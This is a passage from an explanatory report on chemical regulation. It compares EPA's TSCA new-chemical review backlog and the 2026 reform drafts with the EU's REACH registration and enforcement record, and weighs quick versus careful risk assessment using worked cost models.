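Suppose that an analogue does rats no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and that EPA expects workers to receive 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. The margin between the two doses is 200. If EPA wants a margin of at least 100, the chemical passes. If the assessor instead chooses an analogue that is harmless only up to 1 milligram, the margin falls to 20 and the same chemical needs controls. The choice of analogue is one of the judgments that Douglas worried about, and companies don't always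 know which one EPA chose. One manufacturer told GAO that EPA would not name the analogues it had used, so the company could not tell whether they were suitable.

When EPA decides that a chemical needs controls, it usually negotiates a consent order with the company. The order may require testing, protective equipment, warning labels, or limits on production or releases to water. It binds only the company that filed the notice, so EPA generally issues a significant new use rule, which requires anyone who wants to make or process the chemical outside the order's terms to notify the agency first. EPA can also issue such a rule for a chemical it has cleared, in case someone later proposes a riskier use.

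EPA also has a backlog of these rules. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* is a review by Prero, Culleen and colleagues, lawyers who mostly work for industry. It counts 148 chemicals for which EPA had yet to propose a rule late in 2025, and 194 more for which it had proposed one but not finished it. The lawyers regard the delay as a hurdle to selling new chemicals. The delay also leaves a gap in protection, because the order's conditions don't apply to other manufacturers until the rule is finished.

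More than half of all applications ask for an exemption from the full review. The most common exemption is for chemicals that a company makes in amounts up to 10,000 kilograms a year. EPA has 30 days to assess each request, and the exemption covers only the applicant. In December 2024, EPA issued a rule that made PFAS and other toxic chemicals that persist and accumulate ineligible for this exemption. Environmental and labour groups have challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, partly because they say some of these chemicals can still get expedited review.

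EPA rarely refuses a new chemical outright. From June 2016 to July 2025 it completed 2,299 full notices. It cleared 787 chemicals without restrictions and 1,016 with restrictions, and kept 23 off the market, though the Fifth Circuit later cancelled nine of the orders blocking them. Companies withdrew the other 473 notices, some presumably because EPA was about to impose conditions they couldn't accept and others because they were tired of waiting, but the figures don't separate the two.

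### Counting the backlog

EPA and its auditors disagree on whether the agency misses its deadline. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) counted the calendar days from receipt of a PMN to the end of the review, and found that EPA typically finished within 90 days less than 10 per cent of the time. The count covered 1,163 reviews completed between 2017 and May 2022, according to the National Law Review. EPA replied that it had hardly missed any deadlines, because companies had agreed to suspend the clock in almost every late case. It found only 22 exceptions and attributed them to data-entry errors. GAO's measure is more useful to companies, because they can't sell a chemical while its review is suspended.

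GAO's annual figures show how long reviews took and how often EPA let a chemical through without conditions.

| Year EPA finished the review | PMN reviews finished | Cleared without restrictions | Finished within 90 days | Took more than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 12% | 7% | 53% |
| 2018 | 207 | 27% | 3% | 89% |
| 2019 | 292 | 82% | 14% | 69% |
| 2020 | 237 | 55% | 8% | 70% |
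| 2021 | 85 | 42% | 6% | 71% |
| 2022 (to mid-May) | 20 | 20% | 0% | 90% |

The table leaves out reviews that EPA had not finished. One in ten of the PMNs EPA received in 2018 was still open in May 2022.

The number of chemicals awaiting review depends on how cases are counted. EPA counts every active case, however recent. In *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, counts a case as backlog only once it has passed its deadline. Beveridge & Diamond uses "backlog" for all submissions under section 5 of the Act, which covers new chemicals.

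| Date | Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | EPA | All full notices under review | 436 |
| 1 July 2025 | EPA | All exemption applications under review | 104 |
| January 2026 | American Chemistry Council | PMNs under review for more than 90 days | 409 of 446 |
| 28 May 2026 | American Chemistry Council | New chemicals under review for more than 90 days | 416 of 453 |
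| 28 May 2026 | American Chemistry Council | New chemicals under review for more than a year | 307 |
| 1 June 2026 | Beveridge & Diamond | All section 5 submissions | 571 |

The figure of 307 may be out of date, because the trade association reported the same number in January. Beveridge & Diamond's total had been 584 in January, so the queue shrank slightly in the first five months of 2026.

EPA's backlog of premanufacture notices (PMNs) grew in fiscal year 2025. Prero and colleagues report that the agency completed 135 cases that year, down from 165 the year before. According to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies, the 135 cases are all PMNs and include 21 that companies withdrew or EPA declared invalid, which leaves 114 findings. EPA received 154 PMNs that year, so the backlog grew by 19. The firm adds that EPA put much of its effort in the first half of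 the year into low-volume exemptions. Between November 2024 and July 2025, pending exemption applications fell from 136 to 104, while pending PMNs rose from 411 to 436.

At its recent rate of 135 cases a year, EPA would need about 3.4 years to clear the 453 pending chemicals, even if no more arrived. If it finished every PMN in exactly 90 days, only about 38 would be pending at any time. To clear the 416 overdue cases within three years and keep up with new ones, it would have to complete about 290 a year, more than twice its recent output. EPA reached that pace in 2019, but it cleared four out of five chemicals without conditions that year.

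EPA made 18 findings on premanufacture notices it had received during fiscal year 2025, taking less than six months on average. Prero and colleagues see this as a promising sign, but it is weak evidence that EPA is working faster. Any notice that EPA both receives and decides within one fiscal year must have taken less than twelve months, and the average leaves out the slower reviews from that year because they are still pending.

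### Why the reviews are late

At a Senate committee hearing on 4 March 2026, two witnesses with long experience of the programme gave different explanations. Richard Engler, a chemist at Bergeson & Campbell who testified for an industry coalition, blamed ambiguous wording in the 2016 Act rather than a lack of data (National Law Review, 2026). EPA has to consider whether a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk under "intended, known, and reasonably foreseen" circumstances. Almost any chemical may present a risk in some foreseeable circumstance, so EPA restricts most of them. Engler said EPA restricts even biodegradable substances that it lists as safer ingredients.

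Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under the Biden administration, told the committee that EPA could not carry out any reform without more money and people. She said about 25 per cent of staff across the whole agency, not just the new-chemicals programme, had left in the past year. She also warned that parts of the Senate's proposal could stop EPA from getting the data it needed to complete a review.

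EPA's decisions are good evidence that the Act's wording leaves the agency a lot of room. The share of PMNs that EPA cleared without restrictions rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 82 per cent in 2019 and then fell again, although Congress had not changed the Act. In fiscal year 2025 EPA regulated 84 per cent of the chemicals on which it made findings. It is very unlikely that the safety of the chemicals changed that much so quickly. Decisions on exemptions followed the same pattern. EPA granted 288 and denied none in fiscal year 2019, then granted 156 and denied 119 in fiscal year 2022.

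The wording explains the speed of the reviews less well. In 2019, when EPA imposed the fewest conditions, it met the deadline in only 14 per cent of cases, and 69 per cent took more than 180 days. Reviews that year should have been quick if caution were the main cause of delay, although some of the cases had probably been pending since EPA's stricter period, so the comparison is imperfect. Notices for microorganisms give Engler's side some support. EPA finished 73 to 97 per cent of them within 90 days each year from 2017 to 2021, and it cleared 115 of 116 without restrictions. Clearing a product seems to be much faster than negotiating an order, but there were only about 23 such notices a year.

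Staff numbers fit the timing of the slowdown better. The toxics office's total full-time staff barely changed, from about 300 in 2018 to 305 in 2022, when it thought it needed 374. But in October 2020 a reorganisation moved about 15 per cent of the new-chemicals reviewers to existing chemicals, where EPA also had statutory deadlines to meet. The number of completed PMN reviews fell from 237 in 2020 to 85 in 2021. By June 2022 the New Chemicals Division had two human health assessors. Every PMN needs a health assessment, so extra chemists or engineers could not have raised output much until EPA hired more health assessors. It planned to have about 11, though new recruits needed long training before they could work alone. Engler's coalition can't easily explain the fall by the wording of the Act, which was the same in both years.

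Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process* reports that the Inspector General, EPA's internal watchdog, also found that the agency had too few staff to complete new-chemical reviews on time. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) notes that, according to the Inspector General's plan for fiscal year 2027, some former research staff have since moved to the chemicals office to help with backlogged assessments. They came from the Office of Research and Development, which used to house IRIS, so EPA is reducing one backlog partly with people who used to do its other scientific work.

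Incomplete submissions add to reviewers' work. Bennett, of the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, says in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* that reviewers sometimes receive little more than a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. Bennett counts 36 scientists and thousands of requests, though EPA's own average is about 500 applications a year, or roughly 14 per scientist. Engler is right that companies often have data, but when they send it during a review, EPA has to repeat work, sometimes several times for one chemical. Between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments EPA completed were repeats of this kind.

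EPA's breakdown of the 436 full notices pending in July 2025 gives some support to each side. About 220 were in risk assessment, where a shortage of scientists would cause delays, and 71 were in risk management. Another 59 were waiting for the company to send information, and 86 were waiting for the company to sign an order. Disputes over strict conditions may have held up some of those 86. A third of the queue was therefore waiting on companies, although the trade association counts the whole queue as pending at EPA.

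GAO's 2025 report found that EPA's New Chemicals Division did not follow seven of 13 recommended management practices, such as working out what evidence it needed to judge its own performance. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, wrote that GAO had sided with the manufacturers on the cause of the delays. That goes further than GAO's evidence, which came from interviews with 19 manufacturers and a comparison with the recommended practices. GAO did not measure how much time a better process would save, and nine of the 19 manufacturers asked for more reviewers. EPA accepted both of GAO's recommendations but warned that progress might be limited without a large increase in resources.

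The staff shortage and the unclear standard probably make each other worse. Strict readings of "may present" lead to more orders, and a small staff takes longer to negotiate them. The December 2024 rule is meant to cut rework by getting fuller information at the start, which Beveridge & Diamond think may reduce delays.

### The 2026 drafts and EPA's fees

Congress had a reason to act in 2026 because EPA's authority to charge companies fees for TSCA reviews was due to expire on 30 September. The 2016 Act lets fees cover up to a quarter of the cost of running TSCA, but under EPA's 2018 rule they brought in only about 13 per cent of a cost estimate that the agency called artificially low. The fees may also have discouraged filing, as premanufacture notices fell from 371 in fiscal year 2018 to 178 in fiscal year 2019, which began the month EPA finished the rule. The American Chemistry Council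 attributes the fall in submissions after 2016 to uncertainty about review times.

Committees in both chambers prepared drafts that would renew the fees and amend the Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee held its hearing in January. The Senate draft, which Senator Shelley Moore Capito's office released shortly before the March hearing, dealt mainly with new chemicals. It would sort notices into faster and slower tracks by novelty and complexity, and give chemicals with limited uses a quicker route to market. It would also let EPA-accredited third parties help with parts of a review and define the terms that Engler had complained about.

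One proposed change would replace "will not present" an unreasonable risk with "is not likely to present". EPA already uses the milder phrase for full PMNs, so the change matters for exemptions, which EPA may grant only if the chemical "will not present" such a risk. If the evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance of unreasonable risk, an assessor who takes "will not" literally has to refuse the exemption, but could well find the risk "not likely". An argument for the milder test is that a cap of 10,000 kilograms limits the harm a mistake can do, but exemptions also get a shorter review, which is a reason to demand more certainty. EPA has swung between granting and denying exemptions under the current wording, which suggests that the effect would depend on how it read the new wording.

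Republicans on the Senate committee broadly supported the draft, and no Democrat fully endorsed it. Senator Alex Padilla feared that the draft would allow chemicals onto the market when an understaffed EPA missed a deadline, and Freedhoff compared this to a return to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell, which wrote the National Law Review's account and had supplied one of the witnesses, replied that it saw this possibility only in the draft's "stewardship pathway". Republicans and Democrats agreed that EPA needed adequate resources and supported reviving Sustainable Futures, an EPA programme that would help companies prepare better notices.

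Congress then postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached. A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September extended the fee authority to 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, since they raise revenue, but would probably not make wider changes to the Act.

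### Who bears the delay

Since 2016, a new chemical has had to stay off the market until EPA makes a finding on it, even when the agency is short of staff. Before then, EPA's silence did not keep a chemical off the market. The quality of a finding depends on the reviewers, who often have to work from models and data on similar chemicals. An environmental group told GAO that speed was the wrong measure of the programme because Congress wanted thorough reviews. A rule that made AI models wait for a finding would also depend on the quality of its evaluators.

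Delays can also harm health. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace. In June 2022, the head of EPA's chemicals office agreed that late reviews had held back new chemicals and that companies sometimes design these to replace riskier ones. Six of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed said that delays gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. A company with a safer solvent could have to wait for permission to compete with methylene chloride, which is currently free of its 2024 restrictions.

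This raises F, the loss from a needless restriction, in the earlier formula for when to hold a product back. With F at 1 and the harm from a missed hazard at 19, the threshold was 5 per cent. If a harmless new product would also have prevented 4 units of harm by replacing an old one, F rises to 5 and the threshold to about 21 per cent. A regulator that ignores the old product will therefore hold back too many substitutes.

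EPA generally reviews notices in the order they arrive, so a safer substitute gets no priority over any other chemical. It has made some exceptions. In 2022 it set up standard reviews for biofuels and for the mixed metal oxides in electric-vehicle batteries, and for biofuels it combined six risk assessments into one report. One manufacturer suggested to GAO that EPA sort all notices by risk and give faster reviews to the chemicals that seem least dangerous.

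## REACH, the European rule that companies must supply data first

In 2006 the European Union adopted REACH, a regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. It took effect in June 2007 and applied the principle of "no data, no market" to old and new substances alike. Companies had to file data on an existing chemical by a fixed date or stop selling it, whereas under TSCA they could keep selling it without data unless EPA ordered tests under section 4.

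### Registration and its deadlines

Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year in the EU must send a registration dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The dossier describes the substance's properties, its hazards and people's exposure to it. The amount of data required increases with the tonnage, so a company selling thousands of tonnes must cover long-term health effects that a small importer can leave out. Companies that sell the same substance normally file jointly.

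According to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018), a review of its first ten years of checks, companies had until 2010 to register existing substances sold in volumes of 1,000 tonnes or more. The deadline was 2013 for 100 to 1,000 tonnes and 31 May 2018 for 1 to 100 tonnes. Because the deadlines depended on volume, companies and officials did not have to argue over the order chemical by chemical.

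REACH does not always require companies to supply all the test data first. A company that lacked one of the longer tests required above 100 tonnes could register with a proposal to carry it out. ECHA published proposals that involved vertebrate animals, in case somebody already had the results, and decided whether each test should go ahead. It had examined 1,348 proposals by the end of 2017. Companies could also justify leaving a test out, or use results from a similar substance, a method known as read-across.

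ECHA requires tests but doesn't judge whether a substance is safe before its sale begins. EPA must make a finding on each new chemical but doesn't require tests up front, and American companies complain of long waits that European companies rarely face. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, objects in *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe* that authorities have to let a chemical onto the market within three weeks, before they have a basic understanding of its hazards.

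### What the dossiers contained

By the end of 2017, 12,242 companies had registered 17,143 substances, and ECHA held 67,005 registrations because several companies may register the same substance. Registrations had reached nearly 90,000 when the last deadline passed, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* EPA required tests for 185 chemicals in the first 26 years of its testing program. This comparison overstates REACH's advantage, because many dossiers relied on old studies or on read-across, but the difference is too large for that to explain fully.

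The law originally required ECHA to check only 5 per cent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The table shows its checks up to the end of 2017.

| Tonnes a year | Dossiers | Checked | Share checked | Checked dossiers with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 18,408 | 1,350 | 7.3% | 69% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11,342 | 430 | 3.8% | 77% |
| 10 to 100 | 5,714 | 71 | 1.2% | 63% |
| 1 to 10 | 6,929 | 101 | 1.5% | 31% |

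ECHA mostly picked dossiers that its screening suggested were missing information, so the last column is weak evidence about the other dossiers. The missing items were often expensive ones, such as studies of harm to unborn animals.

In a broader study for Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), *REACH Compliance* (2017), Oertel, Maul and colleagues examined 1,814 dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes. They assessed eight "endpoints", the effects or properties that tests measure, such as reproductive harm or build-up in living things. They first screened for standard studies, then examined the reasons companies gave for not supplying them. On average, about a third of the data met the requirements, a third fell short, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion on the rest. The share that fell short ranged from 12 to 61 per cent, depending on the endpoint.

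Compliance was better in the middle band, which covers substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers in this band and studied 500 of them more closely. They judged 45 per cent of the entries compliant and 24 per cent non-compliant, and left 31 per cent undecided.

These percentages are shares of entries, and each dossier has eight entries. If 24 per cent of entries failed at random, the share of dossiers with at least one failure would be 1 − 0.76^8, or about 89 per cent. Failures probably cluster in the worst dossiers, which would make the true share lower, but it must be at least 46 per cent, the failure rate for the worst endpoint. So gaps were common even among dossiers that ECHA had no particular reason to suspect.

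BfR warned against concluding that all of these dossiers were incomplete. Companies have a duty to avoid unnecessary animal tests, so a study may be missing for a legitimate reason, and a third of the entries were too complex to judge. EEB was more critical. It cites a count in which 93 per cent of the dossiers ECHA had checked lacked important data, and calls this "a high rate of illegality". That figure has the same weakness as ECHA's own, because it covers only dossiers the agency chose to check.

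### Why companies filed thin dossiers

When ECHA confirms a gap, it issues a decision telling the company what to supply. In 2017 companies needed two to three years on average to update their dossiers with the results. ECHA then checks the updated dossier. Of the 756 endpoints it followed up that year, 85 per cent had become compliant. For nearly all the others it sent a statement of non-compliance, after which national authorities take over enforcement. EEB estimates that the whole check takes about five years. The substance generally stays on sale in the meantime.

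A company's incentive follows from this. Suppose a missing test costs C and the chance of a check is c. If the only consequence of being caught is having to do the test, skipping it costs c × C on average, which is always less than C. Honesty becomes cheaper only if the company also faces a penalty S such that

S > C × (1 − c) / c

To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed 19 times the cost of the test if the chance of a check is 5 per cent, or four times if the chance is 20 per cent. According to EEB, few firms have lost access to the market or paid a fine for misleading hazard data. The calculation exaggerates the temptation somewhat, because ECHA looks for suspicious dossiers and some companies want good data for their own protection. Even so, more checks and heavier penalties can probably substitute for each other, and REACH seems to have begun with little of either.

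ECHA also found that companies had never updated a large share of their dossiers. A registration can therefore become outdated, as an IRIS assessment can, although REACH requires the company to keep it current.

### The queue moves from testing to checking

The European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum share of dossiers checked from 5 to 20 per cent. ECHA was also to screen every dossier filed before the 2018 deadline and check at least 30 per cent of substances. It was to finish by 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and by 2027 for the rest.

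By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 15,500 registrations, 23 per cent of the total, covering 3,200 substances (Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*). Much of the increase from 4.6 per cent in 2017 probably comes from the way ECHA counts. It carried out 313 checks in 2024, compared with 222 in 2017. Because companies share data, those 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations for 272 substances. At that rate, ECHA would need more than 50 years to check the remaining substances registered by 2017, not counting the thousands of dossiers that arrived for the last deadline.

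Between 2011 and 2013 ECHA ran 1,464 checks, many of them aimed at a few easily spotted gaps, and a typical decision asked for one or two items. From 2015 it concentrated on substances that might cause serious harm and to which people were significantly exposed. It checked fewer dossiers but asked for about five items in each decision, mostly long and expensive studies. ECHA could have reached a higher count with less effort by keeping the early method, but the change was probably right because that method often settled minor points.

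The latest figures from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) cover 2021 to 2025. According to *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, ECHA issued 1,198 decisions asking for 6,693 further items of information and had checked 34.5 per cent of high-tonnage registrations. ECHA's report acknowledged a backlog in following up those decisions. Thousands of companies produced the first round of data at the same time, but a single agency has to review it.

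### From checking to restricting

National authorities study suspect substances in a separate step called substance evaluation, because a complete dossier doesn't settle whether a substance needs restrictions. Between 2012 and 2017 they evaluated 221 substances and needed more information on 159, of which only 12 had reached a conclusion by the end of 2017. In an earlier report, EEB estimated that the procedure took seven to nine years when data were missing. CIRS Group reports that the backlog has since largely cleared, with an average of 24 evaluations concluded a year between 2021 and 2025 against seven new ones.

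Authorities then have two main ways to act, restriction and authorisation. To restrict a substance, a member state or ECHA makes the case for limiting it, ECHA's scientific committees give an opinion, and the Commission proposes a rule. Under authorisation, ECHA places a "substance of very high concern" on a candidate list, and if the substance moves on to the authorisation list, companies have to apply for permission to keep using it.

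EEB reviewed 1,109 chemical dossiers that had entered these procedures since 2007. The median time was 20 months to discuss the measures and another five years and seven months or nine years and three months to adopt them, depending on the legal route. Adding these medians gives a rough total of seven to eleven years after the hazard is known. EPA took seven to eight years from choosing its first ten chemicals to issuing its five rules, including the risk evaluations.

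Bisphenol A, used in plastics and food-container coatings, entered EU regulation in 2003. Officials declared it a substance of very high concern in 2017. Five years later, the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) reported that the Commission had put further controls on hold while Europe used more than a million tonnes a year. PFOA, a forever chemical, took 11 years to restrict. The Commission had also frozen controls on the phthalate DEHP for seven years.

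In these cases the delay came after ECHA had finished its work. EEB found that the Commission normally held ECHA's recommendations for more than 17 months, and that measures for 45 per cent of 192 dossiers were on hold. EEB is a campaign group and chose its own examples, but the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, found similar delays in authorisation. The Commission has three months to draft a decision on an application but took 14.5 months on average. Companies that had applied on time could keep using the substance while they waited, so they benefited from the delay.

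The pace of restriction under REACH has improved. EEB counted 0.9 restrictions a year, down from 1.9 under the previous law. In July 2026 the Commission reported 11 adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). The adopted restrictions average about 2.4 a year. The number of restrictions understates the number of chemicals restricted, because one restriction can cover a whole group.

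### How far the burden of proof moved

REACH made companies responsible for producing data, but authorities must still show that a substance is dangerous before they can restrict it. The EEB argues that poor dossiers shift the work of producing data back to authorities, who must spend years obtaining what companies should have filed. Companies have to justify continued use only under authorisation, which starts from a candidate list of 253 substances out of many thousands.

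The record is strong evidence that a threat to sales gets companies to file data quickly, which EPA's power to order tests had failed to do. It is weaker evidence that the data are valuable, since BfR could vouch for less than half of the entries it checked. These figures don't measure whether fewer people became ill. The case also can't show what strict checks from the start would have achieved, because the EU accepted thin dossiers and corrected some later. The question of who checks the work would also arise for AI developers who document their own evaluations, as EU law requires of some.

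The rule is also less effective for imports. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) cites 2,603 inspections in 29 European countries, in which one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. European manufacturers who paid for tests were competing with importers who had not.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

In October 2020, the Commission announced a revision of REACH intended to improve dossiers, simplify restriction and authorisation, and deal with unregistered imports. After several postponements, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version on 26 September 2025. Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose a revision, because companies needed legal certainty (National Law Review's *Commission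 Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026)).

The Commission now intends to change REACH through comitology, a procedure in which committees of national officials approve technical rules without a full vote of Parliament. Weizman (2026), in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, called the plan a "power grab" that would please the chemicals lobby. Comitology can do more than it sounds, though. The increase in checks from 5 to 20 per cent went through the REACH Committee, where member states agreed to it unanimously. But larger reforms now look unlikely, including the registration of polymers, the class of substances that includes most plastics, according to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*

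Industry associations supported the decision. VCI, which represents German chemical companies, said that firms needed less bureaucracy and that REACH was already among the strictest chemical laws in the world (SCI's *EU REACH regulation*). Environmental groups blamed lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 93 meetings between commissioners and industry and 14 with civil society (Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*). Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner quoted in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026), complained that a dangerous substance may not be restricted until more than ten years after it is first identified, and that a similar, less studied one may then replace it.

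One answer to that last complaint is to restrict chemicals in groups. ECHA's committees are working on a proposal to restrict PFAS as a whole class, the largest assessment they have handled. Roswall said in April that the restriction could still come by the end of 2026.

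## Quicker and less exact assessments of chemicals

Restricting PFAS as a class would spare ECHA from studying thousands of substances one at a time. Regulators can also save time by using a standard formula instead of an expert review, or a short laboratory test instead of a two-year animal study. All of these methods give up some accuracy. Whether the time saved is worth the lost accuracy depends mostly on how long the public would otherwise wait and how serious the extra mistakes would be.

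### California's expedited cancer potencies

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer. They need not warn if the exposure is below the "no significant risk level", a daily intake that adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime cancer risk. To set that level, the state needs an estimate of the chemical's potency. Cranor (1997), a philosopher who had served on the law's scientific advisory panel, wrote in *The Normative Nature of Risk Assessment* that a conventional estimate takes between half a year and five years of one person's time.

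In a conventional assessment, staff at California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) search the whole literature, study how the body absorbs and breaks down the chemical, and choose a dose-response model to suit. OEHHA's *Expedited Cancer Potency Values and Proposed Regulatory Levels* (1992) describes a quicker method. Staff took their data from an existing database of more than 4,000 long-term animal experiments on 1,050 chemicals, used the same model every time, and made no adjustment for how the body handles a chemical.

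For each chemical, staff normally picked the most sensitive species, sex and organ, fitted the model to the tumour counts, and took the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range for the slope at low doses. To convert this slope from animals to people, they multiplied it by the cube root of the ratio of human to animal body weight. Suppose a two-year study of mice gives a slope of 0.01 per milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. For a 70-kilogram person and a 30-gram mouse, the scaling factor is (70 ÷ 0.03)^(1/3), or about 13, so the human slope is about 0.13. The intake that carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 is 0.00001 × 70 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.005 milligrams a day. If the study had lasted only one year, staff would have multiplied the slope by eight, because they assumed that cancer hazard rises with the cube of age.

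OEHHA produced values for 140 chemicals in this way. To check the method, it also calculated quick values for 75 chemicals that regulators had already assessed and compared them with 78 conventional estimates. Ninety per cent of the quick values were within a factor of ten of the conventional ones. The quick values were 20 per cent higher on average, and one standard deviation was a factor of four. Hoover, Zeise and colleagues later published the method in a journal article, *Improving the Regulation of Carcinogens by Expediting Cancer Potency Estimation* (1995), and also reported good agreement.

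Seven of the quick values differed from the conventional ones by more than a factor of ten, and for three of those chemicals regulators had evidence from exposed people. The quick value for aflatoxin, a mould toxin, was 20 times too high because rats are much more sensitive to it than humans. The error for benzidine, once common in dye-making, was more dangerous because it made the chemical look safer than it is. Benzidine causes far more bladder cancer in humans than animal tests suggest. For epichlorohydrin, the quick method relied on an experiment in which hairballs in the rats' stomachs had distorted the results.

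The agreement elsewhere is limited evidence that the estimates are right, because the quick and conventional methods mostly relied on the same kind of animal experiment and often the same model. If rats are a poor guide to human risk, both estimates will be wrong. The comparison does show that the extra years of work seldom changed the estimate much. Still, few chemicals in a backlog have good human data, so a careful assessor would often have little to add to the quick estimate.

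OEHHA also decided that it would generally not change a published level if a later analysis came within a factor of four of it, since a difference that small might only reflect the method's uncertainty. IRIS had no such rule and repeatedly reopened unfinished assessments when new studies appeared.

The procedure shortens the assessment but not the testing before it. Cranor estimated that an animal cancer study took five to seven years and cost about $2 million. It therefore works only for chemicals already tested on animals, which excludes most of the TSCA Inventory.

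### When a rough answer is better

Cranor (1995) reported in *The Social Benefits of Expedited Risk Assessments* that US regulators had not acted on hundreds of substances that had caused cancer in animals. He modelled the cost to society of conventional and expedited assessment, first under the agencies' usual presumptions and then under the assumption that animal data and potency estimates were extremely unreliable. Expedited assessment had the lower total cost in both cases, for a wide range of values placed on each kind of mistake. He concluded that it was better to study many known carcinogens a little less thoroughly than to study a few very carefully while the others waited.

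In his 1997 article he gave the quantity to minimise as

(missed hazards × cost of each) + (false alarms × cost of each) + cost of the procedure

This extends the usual argument about inductive risk, which weighs false alarms against missed hazards but not the effort of avoiding either. Cranor thought that scientists' habit of guarding mainly against false alarms suited research better than public health.

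Suppose there are 100 chemicals on the market, 10 of them hazardous, and a regulator looks 20 years ahead. An unrestricted hazardous chemical does 1 unit of harm a year, and a needless restriction does c units of harm a year. Careful assessors make no mistakes and can study five chemicals a year. A hazardous chemical waits 10 years on average before they reach it, so the 10 hazardous chemicals do 10 × 10 = 100 units of harm in total.

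Suppose a quick test covers all the chemicals in the first year, catches 80 per cent of the hazardous ones and correctly clears 80 per cent of the harmless ones. All ten hazardous chemicals do harm during the first year, which adds 10 to the total. The test misses two of them, which do harm for the other 19 years and add another 38. It also wrongly flags 18 harmless chemicals, and restricting them for 19 years adds 18 × 19 × c = 342c. The total is 48 + 342c, which is less than 100 if c is below about 0.15, so the quick test is better only if a needless restriction is less than about a seventh as bad as an unrestricted hazard.

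The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If careful assessment took less than 4.8 years on average, the quick test would do worse even if needless restrictions did no harm. If only one chemical in the 100 were hazardous, the quick test would do better only if c were below about 0.014.

The regulator could also combine the two methods. It could use the quick test to move the 26 suspects to the front of the queue for careful assessment, without restricting any of them until the assessors had finished. The eight hazardous suspects would then wait 3.6 years on average, and the two that the test missed would wait about 13.6 years, for a total of about 56 years. Alternatively, the regulator could restrict all 26 at once and lift the restriction from each harmless one when the assessors cleared it, after another 2.6 years on average.

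| Policy | Total cost | c = 0.05 | c = 0.15 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assessment in random order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quick test only | 48 + 342c | 65 | 99 | 219 |
| Quick test decides who is assessed first | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Restrict suspects at once, then assess them first | 35 + 47c | 37 | 42 | 59 |

Provisionally restricting suspect chemicals is the best of the four policies unless c exceeds about 0.44, when it is better to use the quick test only to order the queue. Relying on the quick test alone is never best. This suggests that much of the benefit of a rough answer comes from using it to decide which chemicals to examine next. The example assumes that regulators will lift mistaken restrictions promptly, and even if they do, companies that have already redesigned their products may not switch back.

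Delay also has drawbacks when companies must wait for a review before they can sell a chemical. Cranor noted that some parties to these debates had argued for slow, thorough study of chemicals already on sale but quick reviews of new ones, a position he considered self-interested.

### Estimates of the value of speed

Economists and toxicologists have tried to replace such invented numbers with more realistic ones. Omenn and Lave (1986), in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*, argued that the latest laboratory tests, such as those for mutations in bacteria, were accurate enough to screen the many chemicals that nobody had properly tested for cancer. Lave and others later compared the two-year rodent study with no testing and found that the study was not worth its cost for most chemicals. Cranor calculated that short-term tests were better than animal studies for provisionally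 identifying carcinogens if at least 7.5 per cent of all chemicals were carcinogens, but nobody knows whether the chemicals on the Inventory reach that share.

Price, Hubbell and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, calculated a testing programme's cost per correct decision, taking into account how many years regulators could use the result. Their standard hypothetical test took ten years and cost $5 million. Making it five times cheaper cut the cost per correct decision fivefold, while making it five times faster cut it 14-fold on average (3.4-fold to 49-fold, depending on the time horizon). Making it five times more precise cut the cost only 1.1-fold when regulators only had to decide whether a risk was acceptable, and 1.6-fold when they also had to choose among three levels of control.

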